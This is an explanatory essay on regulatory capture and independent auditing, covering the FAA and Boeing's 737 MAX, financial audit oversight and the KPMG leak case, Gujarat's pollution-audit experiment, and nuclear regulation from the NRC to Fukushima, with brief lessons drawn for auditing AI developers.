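In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two leaders of the 737 MAX programme knew about the survey but told congressional staff they did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. Boeing had little reason to exaggerate the problem in an internal survey, and the figures reached Congress through a whistleblower.

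The FAA's own staff had similar worries. Between October 2019 and February 2020, a contractor invited all 7,147 members of the agency's aviation safety organization to take a survey, and 1,814 responded.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately | 43% |
| The same view, among aircraft certification staff | 54% |
| Outside pressure gets in the way of safety decisions, among aircraft certification staff | 56% |
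| Safety concerns will not be addressed | 49% |
| Comfortable reporting safety issues | 69% |

Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. The survey also took place after two crashes had drawn attention to delegation. But 43% of the 1,814 respondents is about 780 people, so even if every employee who didn't respond was content, more than a tenth of the organization thought the FAA was delegating badly.

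The House committee also describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Bringing every delegated task back into the agency would not have helped if managers then ignored the specialists doing the work.

### The case for delegation

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA cannot employ enough specialists. Its office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, about two dozen of them engineers. Replacing Boeing's representatives one for one would have meant hiring 1,500 people with skills that manufacturers also want. The new hires might also have known less about a new aircraft than the engineers designing it.

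This is a good argument for delegating most of the work, but not for delegating the approval of MCAS. The FAA needed enough experienced engineers to review the few documents that were critical to the aircraft's safety itself, and to notice when a familiar system had changed so much that it was effectively new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review doubted that the FAA had enough of them, since only six of its engineers in the Boeing office were senior.

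Defenders also point to aviation's safety record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers in the United States had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation was widespread throughout this period, so it is compatible with very safe flying.

It is harder to tell how much delegation contributed. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduce accidents, and many of the aircraft in service predated the 2005 changes. The 787 and the 737 MAX were both certified under the newer system, and regulators grounded both, the 787 because of battery fires. The American figures exclude the two MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines.

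### The reforms of 2020 and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It gave the FAA a say in appointing individual representatives, protected their right to contact the agency directly, and prohibited companies from interfering with their work. It also restricted the FAA's delegation of certification for critical new features. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, which would include MCAS.

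The act would probably have made it harder for Boeing to keep the 2012 simulator result to itself. It did not change who pays the representatives. In 2024 an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing's managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with the representatives than before, but could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The inspector general also concluded in the 2021 audit that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification guidance and processes (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

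On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to allow a repair, and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

This was a manufacturing failure, not a design failure like MCAS. It happened after the FAA had taken back the final check in 2019 and begun issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX itself, including this one. An independent inspector at the end of the production line could easily miss bolts hidden behind a cabin wall, particularly when the factory had no proper record of the work.

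The FAA responded by limiting 737 MAX production and increasing its inspections. A later inspector general audit found weaknesses in how the agency identified and resolved production problems at Boeing, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

### Boeing gets its authority back

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) extended Boeing's authority to all new aircraft of both types, after finding comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. As Airways points out, the decision covers the approval of individual aircraft and does not involve recertifying either design.

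Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both sets of inspectors examined aircraft from the same factories. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient about common defects, the difference would probably have appeared. But Boeing's staff knew that their future authority depended on the comparison, so they had an unusually strong reason to be careful.

The test could reveal little about rare defects. Suppose one aircraft in 500 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts, and the two sides had together issued 400 certificates. There would be a 45% chance that none of the 400 aircraft had such a fault, so even perfect inspectors would have found nothing. Both sides could also miss the same hidden defect and report identical results.

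The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time on the earlier stages of production. The door plug case supports this, since an inspector had a better chance of noticing the problem while the panel was open than after the aircraft was finished. The benefit depends on the FAA moving those inspectors to the factory floor and keeping them there. The agency renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years in May 2025, so the next review is due in 2028.

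### Who audits the regulators

Aviation regulators also face outside examination. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for international aviation. Since 1999 it has audited governments, not airlines, on how well they enforce those standards.

An ICAO audit covers eight elements of a government's oversight, from its aviation laws and the training of its inspectors to its licensing, surveillance and handling of known problems. Auditors work through several hundred standard questions and ask for evidence, such as inspection records. The main score is

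effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100%

so a country with satisfactory answers to 560 of 700 applicable questions scores 80%. ICAO publishes the scores by country and subject. If auditors find that a regulator is allowing an airline or airport to operate without meeting minimum standards, and the government doesn't correct this quickly, ICAO also publishes a "significant safety concern".

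These audits are good at identifying regulators that have no qualified inspectors or no power to ground an unsafe airline, but they would probably not have found the problem with MCAS. The FAA had laws, engineers and written procedures for supervising Boeing, and the inspector general, who had far more time than an auditor, found that the FAA had followed its process. To find the flaw, an auditor would have had to choose the 737 MAX, then choose MCAS, and ask for documents that the FAA itself had never seen.

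ICAO cannot fine a government or close an airline, but other countries can act on what its auditors find. Since 1992, the FAA has done its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It puts a country in Category 1 if the country's regulator meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing American flights but can't add new ones. American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under a shared flight number.

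Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. In between, its airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market, however safe they were. That seems unfair to a well-run airline, but the risk of losing money gives the whole industry a reason to press its government for a stronger regulator, including companies that would normally prefer a weak one.

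The EU goes further and bans unsafe airlines. It barred Lion Air from 2007 to 2016. Peer reviews of nuclear regulators carry no comparable commercial penalty.

The system depends on shared standards. An American official can tell Mexico that it has fallen short of rules it accepted when it joined ICAO, which is easier to defend than demanding that it copy American law. The system also depends on governments letting foreign auditors see their records, and on a market that airlines need. A bad rating matters much less to a country whose airlines fly only at home.

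The same dependence makes it hard to discipline the most powerful regulators. Few governments could realistically shut out American airlines over the FAA's poor supervision of Boeing. They could still reject its judgment of one aircraft, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. European regulators then reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again, which they could do because Boeing needed their approval to sell and deliver aircraft in Europe.

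Governments could use market access in a similar way for AI, for instance by accepting a foreign regulator's certificate only if outside auditors had examined that regulator. They would first have to agree on what a competent AI regulator does, and American, European and Chinese safety checks currently test for quite different things. As with a British ban on sales, the threat of losing market access would work only on developers that wanted to sell abroad.

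## Auditors paid by the companies they audit: accounting and pollution control

Boeing employed the people who approved its designs on the regulator's behalf. Financial auditors work for outside firms, but the companies they audit hire and pay those firms. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat also hired and paid their pollution auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress created a body to inspect financial auditors but let companies keep paying them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a more drastic reform in Gujarat, under which the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

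### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, used a network of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved those accounts year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. An Andersen partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk.

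Some people at Andersen objected to Enron's accounting. Carl Bass, who belonged to a group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions, disputed several of its methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work, according to internal documents that congressional investigators later released.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about the audit, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had stopped auditing public companies.

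This conflict can matter even when an auditor isn't corrupt. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that judged the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

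### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded to Enron and a similar scandal at the telecommunications company WorldCom by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress tried to weaken the tie between auditor and client in three ways.

- An audit firm can no longer sell its audit clients bookkeeping, financial computer systems and several other services. It can still sell them tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
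- The partner who leads an audit, and the one who reviews it, must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Before the act, executives often did this themselves.

A complete ban on other services would still have left Andersen with $25 million a year to lose, down from $52 million. A new audit partner has fewer friendships at the client, but the partner's firm still wants to keep the same fees. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to change audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt that proposal. Independent directors have less reason than executives to hide a bad year, though they too may prefer an auditor who doesn't cause trouble.

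The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers. Companies must pay the levy whatever the inspectors find, so neither they nor their auditors can threaten to switch to another inspector.

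Inspectors visit audit firms every year if they have at least 100 public company clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. According to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, inspectors review how the whole firm works, including its training, independence and partner pay, and also examine individual audits, about 50 to 60 a year at each of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They choose most of these audits based on risk, for example because the company has just made a complicated acquisition.

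The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection. The most widely used figure from these reports is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct.

### Whether inspections improve audits

The effect of these inspections is hard to measure because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits American public companies, leaving no uninspected group for comparison. Auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States are also subject to PCAOB inspection, but some governments refused to let the inspectors in, as China did until 2022. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) therefore compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't.

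The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Lamoreaux found the difference both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one, so American inspections seem to have had an effect beyond that of local ones.

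The study reports an association, and countries weren't randomly assigned to admit or refuse foreign inspectors. A government that keeps foreign inspectors out may also have weaker courts or a less independent press, and either could make auditors less careful. The measures are also indirect. An auditor might issue more warnings because it is doing better work or because it wants to protect itself from criticism.

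Other studies avoid some of these problems by comparing American firms with one another. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profit figures once a company's auditor came under the new regime. This is what one would expect if investors trusted the figures more, though inspections that achieve very little could also reassure investors.

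*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) examines what auditors did after inspectors criticised them. Its results suggest that they corrected the problems. The study gives several reasons why inspections might have failed to achieve this. Inspectors don't choose audits at random, so fixing the faults they find may do little for the rest of the firm's work. Fixing them also costs money, and clients are more likely to dismiss an auditor that starts reporting more weaknesses.

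The studies' findings agree, and together they are fairly good evidence that inspections help. None of the studies had a direct way to check whether an auditor had told the truth.

### How KPMG got the inspectors' list

A firm can also improve its inspection results without improving its audits. In 2013 inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC*. KPMG then recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm.

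The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleges that Sweet downloaded confidential inspection material before he left the PCAOB, and that Cynthia Holder, an inspector there, gave him access to more and then joined KPMG too. It also alleges that a third PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked plans for future inspections to Holder while he was looking for a job at KPMG.

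The SEC found that between 2015 and 2017, senior KPMG staff obtained lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, along with its criteria for selecting them. These staff worked in the office responsible for the quality of the firm's audits. An SEC official told Accounting Today that in 2016 they used one of these lists to revise the records of audits on which KPMG had already issued its opinion.

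An invented example shows how valuable such a list is. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 300 of them deficient. Inspectors who pick 50 at random will find about 15 deficient ones. To cut that number to about 5 honestly, the firm would have to improve 200 audits. With the list, it only has to fix the paperwork for 10, and the other 290 deficient audits stay unchanged.

KPMG admitted the conduct in June 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered the sharing of answers to internal training exams by KPMG auditors. The SEC had charged Wada and five KPMG officials individually in 2018.

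The SEC could hardly have closed KPMG, because the largest companies would then have had only three firms to choose from. The case also shows unusually clearly the trouble with staff moving between checkers and the companies they check, since all three people who took or leaked the information had jobs at KPMG in mind. A cooling-off period might have made the leaks less tempting, because none of them could have expected to start work there soon.

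### Who supervises the PCAOB

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its budget and levy every year, and can review an inspection report if the audit firm objects to it. The SEC can use these powers to correct poor inspection, but the administration in power can also use them to weaken the PCAOB when it is inspecting well.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the provision, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members. It approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4% to $306 million. In Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026),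 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described the levy as a tax on companies and warned of excessive burdens on business.

The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY and retired in 2019 (Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026)). He therefore knows how audit firms respond to inspections, but he also oversees inspections of his former employer.

Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the PCAOB's quality control standard, which Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, calls the foundation of this plan. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that in June the PCAOB had proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems.

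There is a reasonable case for his plan, because a good system of quality control affects every audit, whereas inspectors can read only a small fraction of the files. Logothetis has said that inspectors may end up looking at more files, concentrating on the riskiest part of each. He compared the PCAOB with the Federal Aviation Administration and said the PCAOB's main job was to prevent "crashes", meaning major audit failures (CFO Brew). But the FAA followed its established process when it certified the 737 MAX, which shows the danger of relying on systems. The PCAOB also normally keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential, so the change could move its most important findings out of public view.

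The SEC may also be preparing to take over some of the PCAOB's work. In March 2026 it advertised for lawyers to lead a new group that would investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers that the main responsibility for punishing auditors may be moving to the SEC. One reason this might be an improvement, given by the SEC's chief accountant, is that the PCAOB has to keep its cases secret until they end, so firms drag them out. In August the PCAOB announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it does not seem to be giving up on enforcement, since in November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

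The first inspection reports under the new members came out on 13 August 2026. The share of Big Four audits with a serious deficiency had fallen from 20% to 8% in a year, and at EY from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog questions whether audits could have improved so quickly. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's fall, but it offered no explanation for this one. The dates on the reports were also unusual, spread over nine weeks with EY's last, whereas all four reports in 2025 had the same date.

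The essay suggests that firms may have persuaded the PCAOB's members or the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. It acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The drop is too large to be chance if the inspectors chose similar audits in both years. But they choose audits by risk, so a change in how they judged risk could explain part of it.

A company's audit committee can ask its auditor which findings were in the draft report but not the final one, and Congress could ask the PCAOB, but the public can't find out. If the PCAOB published just the number of findings removed at each firm, outsiders could tell whether to be suspicious, though publishing it might require a change in the law.

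### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant in a heavily polluting industry had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

Gujarat's system already had several safeguards. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, which forced the rotation of audit firms that Congress rejected in 2002.

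Even so, nobody trusted the results. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. The economists chose 233 plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

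1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges went back to the plants unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited such plants themselves.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

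Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

The ordinary system was badly corrupted. For fine particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% of them exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a plant that barely complied would attract less attention than one that looked very clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

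The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations where the plant wasn't paying them. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and didn't just attract honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less than those in the ordinary group, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of waste in water, a fall that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, which is twice the legal limit. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group increase the overall difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to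 between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, and only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The others probably didn't because they had little to fear from honest audits. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

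### Why the parts of the reform depend on each other

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentives. Suppose an auditor who reports a violation loses the plant as a client, and with it $2,000 in future profit. An auditor caught lying loses its licence, worth $8,000. The chance of getting caught is 1% in the ordinary system and 20% with repeat measurements.

| Who chooses the auditor | Chance of getting caught | What honesty costs the auditor | Expected cost of lying | What the auditor does |
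|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 1% | $2,000 | $80 | Lies |
| The plant | 20% | $2,000 | $1,600 | Lies |
| A lottery | 1% | Nothing | $80 | Tells the truth unless a bribe exceeds $80 |
| A lottery | 20% | Nothing | $1,600 | Tells the truth unless a bribe exceeds $1,600 |

If an honest report would cost a plant $1,000 in penalties, the plant will pay a bribe of $100 but not one of $1,600. In this example, neither the lottery nor the repeat measurements would be enough without the other. Duflo and colleagues make the same argument about their reforms, and add that the fee has to cover the cost of the work because an auditor who can't afford to take measurements will invent them.

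### What the experiment cannot show

Because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus may have had an effect. But the bonus wasn't assigned at random, so something else might have changed at the same time.

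The experiment also lasted only two years. The colleges that repeated the measurements could eventually have started taking bribes too, in which case the state would have needed someone to check them. The economists tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

Pollution was also unusually easy to check because everyone agreed on what to measure and how, and a second team could repeat a reading within days at little cost. AI auditors have no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone build a weapon, and a second team might need weeks to repeat a thorough test. Regulators could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily for AI auditors, but would find it harder to copy the repeat measurements that discouraged bribery.

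Assigning auditors by annual lottery would not suit every kind of audit. An accountant needs time to learn a large company's books, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. An auditor who has to understand an AI developer's training records would probably need longer too.

A later study of accountants suggests that repeat checks can improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign audit firms that the PCAOB had inspected because of their American-listed clients. The study examined these firms' audits of companies without an American listing, from 55 countries. These audits improved after a firm's first inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that inspectors might come. The firms can't have been improving these audits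 to satisfy PCAOB inspectors, because the PCAOB inspects only audits of companies listed in the United States.

This may be because an established accounting firm has more to lose than a small pollution auditor. If the licence in the invented example were worth $20,000, a 20% chance of losing it would cost the auditor $4,000 on average, and the auditor would tell the truth even though the plant had hired it. But the auditor has to believe that the regulator would take the licence away, and KPMG kept its licence after using stolen inspection lists.

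## Nuclear power: regulators tied to industry or government

A nuclear regulator may answer to a minister or president who wants reactors built quickly, although it doesn't have to win clients as an audit firm does. In 1974 the US Congress separated nuclear regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. Japan kept both in one ministry until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Since 2025 the White House has put heavy pressure on the American regulator, and a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 probably removed the regulator's main legal protection.

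### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and decided whether the plants were safe. An official who demanded an expensive safety feature was therefore slowing a programme that the agency's commissioners wanted to speed up.

The conflict became hard to ignore at hearings that began in 1972, when some of the commission's own specialists doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as designed. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs these systems to supply water if a large pipe breaks. Critics accused the commission of playing down the specialists' doubts.

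Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its research and promotional work eventually passed to the Department of Energy. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The NRC has five commissioners with fixed five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

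### What Japan's regulator knew before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, or NISA, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry, so someone who was strict with a power company might later have to work with it on building reactors.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded most of the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

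In 2006 NISA studied flooding with the power companies and learned that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all electrical power at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA knew that the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had not dealt with this risk, but it did not order TEPCO to do so. In 2009 a geologist advising NISA pointed out that an enormous tsunami had flooded the same coast in the year 869. NISA still accepted TEPCO's interim earthquake review, which did not cover this danger.

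TEPCO knew more about the tsunami risk than NISA did. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which the company then believed was protected against tsunamis of up to 5.7 metres. TEPCO asked for more research instead of building defences, and gave NISA the figure only four days before the accident.

The rules on power loss were also weak. A 1990 guideline did not require designers to plan for a long blackout, on the assumption that engineers would restore power quickly. A few years later, a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government advisory body, reconsidered the guideline and asked the power companies to draft the reasons for leaving it unchanged. The companies would have had to pay for any extra batteries and generators that a stricter guideline required.

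### The parliamentary investigation

Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the accident, with the power to demand documents. It held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO had more expertise than NISA and lobbied against new rules. NISA also had its own reason to avoid new rules. Ordering improvements would have suggested that existing plants were unsafe, which could have helped opponents suing to close them.

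The parliamentary commission on the Fukushima disaster found that TEPCO and the regulators had deliberately postponed decisions, and it rejected TEPCO's argument that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). The commission traced the root causes to organisations and rules more than to the competence of individuals, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *Report*.

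Japanese courts later acquitted TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges doubted that the tsunami forecast was reliable enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant. The acquittals do not excuse NISA, because a regulator can require watertight doors and a generator on higher ground without being sure that a tsunami is coming.

### What the 2012 reform changed

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five members have fixed terms and make their own decisions. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. As a rule, its staff can't return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. It can also require existing plants to meet new safety standards, whereas NISA had often relied on companies to improve their plants voluntarily.

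In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first such refusal under the new standards, and it was expensive for the owner. But the industry ministry had regained some influence in 2023, when parliament gave it the power to decide how long reactors may operate. The authority must still approve their safety.

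### When other countries review the regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises peer reviews of national nuclear regulators. A government invites a team, and its regulator first assesses itself against IAEA standards. Senior regulators from other countries then read its documents, interview its staff and watch some inspections, usually for up to two weeks. They make recommendations where the regulator falls short of a standard, and a second team should visit a few years later to check progress. The IAEA can't compel a government to follow the recommendations.

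A team that visited Japan in June 2007 recommended that the government clarify how NISA's role differed from the Nuclear Safety Commission's. It also encouraged NISA to keep developing its approach to accidents more severe than those the plants were designed for. By March 2011 the two bodies' roles still overlapped, measures against severe accidents were still largely voluntary, and no follow-up team had come.

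The reviewers lacked the power to enforce their advice, but they also misjudged NISA's independence. They found that it was effectively independent of the officials who promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Even a government that followed all their advice could have left NISA inside the ministry, so the power to enforce it would not have corrected the mistake. The reviewers probably saw NISA's formal powers and procedures more easily than its habit of giving way to TEPCO.

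At the next full review, in January 2016, the IAEA team told Japan's new regulator to improve its inspections, and in 2017 Japan changed the law to give inspectors freer access to plants. The IAEA had no more power than in 2007, but Japan now had a regulator that wanted to improve and a public that remembered Fukushima. Peer review can help such a regulator get stronger laws, but it is much less useful when the government wants a weak regulator.

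### The industry's own inspectors

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

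INPO gives the rating to the company's chief executive but does not publish it. Chief executives have compared ratings at private meetings, where a bad one is embarrassing because the others know what it means. A bad rating can also cost the company money, because the mutual insurer that covers most American plants against property damage requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

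Companies accept this because a serious accident at one plant would hurt all of them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes at plants across the country, and the public became more suspicious of every operator. The political scientist Joseph Rees therefore called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

The companies are also required by law to share the cost of accidents. If damage to the public exceeds the $500 million that a plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors could owe over $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

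INPO's peer pressure does not always work. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did not make adequate changes. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a harsh letter about the company's management, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

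The main objection to INPO is its secrecy. People who live near a plant can't see its rating, and nobody outside the industry can easily tell whether INPO has become lenient. A campaign group sued for access to INPO reports held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep information confidential if a company had supplied it voluntarily and would not normally make it public.

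INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that workers speak more openly about mistakes if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is plausible, and the secrecy does less harm because the NRC does its own inspections and publishes most of the findings. Without a public regulator, people would have to rely on the industry's own account of its safety. INPO could still publish the number of plants with each rating without identifying anyone who spoke to its inspectors.

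AI developers share a reputation to some extent, and a disaster caused by one would probably bring stricter rules for all. But they compete much more directly than the electric utilities of 1979, most of which had regional monopolies, so OpenAI would be reluctant to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks watching its staff. Developers also have no shared insurance scheme that would make them pay for one another's accidents.

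### The case that the NRC was too cautious

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. It blames the NRC, which it says guards against remote risks while ignoring the harm from the fuels people burn instead. It also says that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more money.

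The hourly fees give the NRC a poor incentive, and air pollution from fossil fuels kills many people. But the number of reactors is weak evidence that the NRC caused the decline. Orders had already collapsed in the 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The two completed reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took nearly four years to license, but construction took far longer and went billions of dollars over budget.

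The order also told the NRC to reconsider its model of radiation risk, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. A common estimate is that one sievert of radiation, a very large dose, raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points. If a million people each receive a thousandth of that dose, the model predicts

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 deaths

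whereas a model with a safe threshold above that dose predicts none. Researchers can't easily settle the question by counting, because around 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway. The NRC kept the proportional model in 2021 when it rejected petitions to abandon it. In July 2026 it proposed removing the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which rests on that model. Whatever the merits of the change, the NRC made it after an order that had already called the model unscientific.

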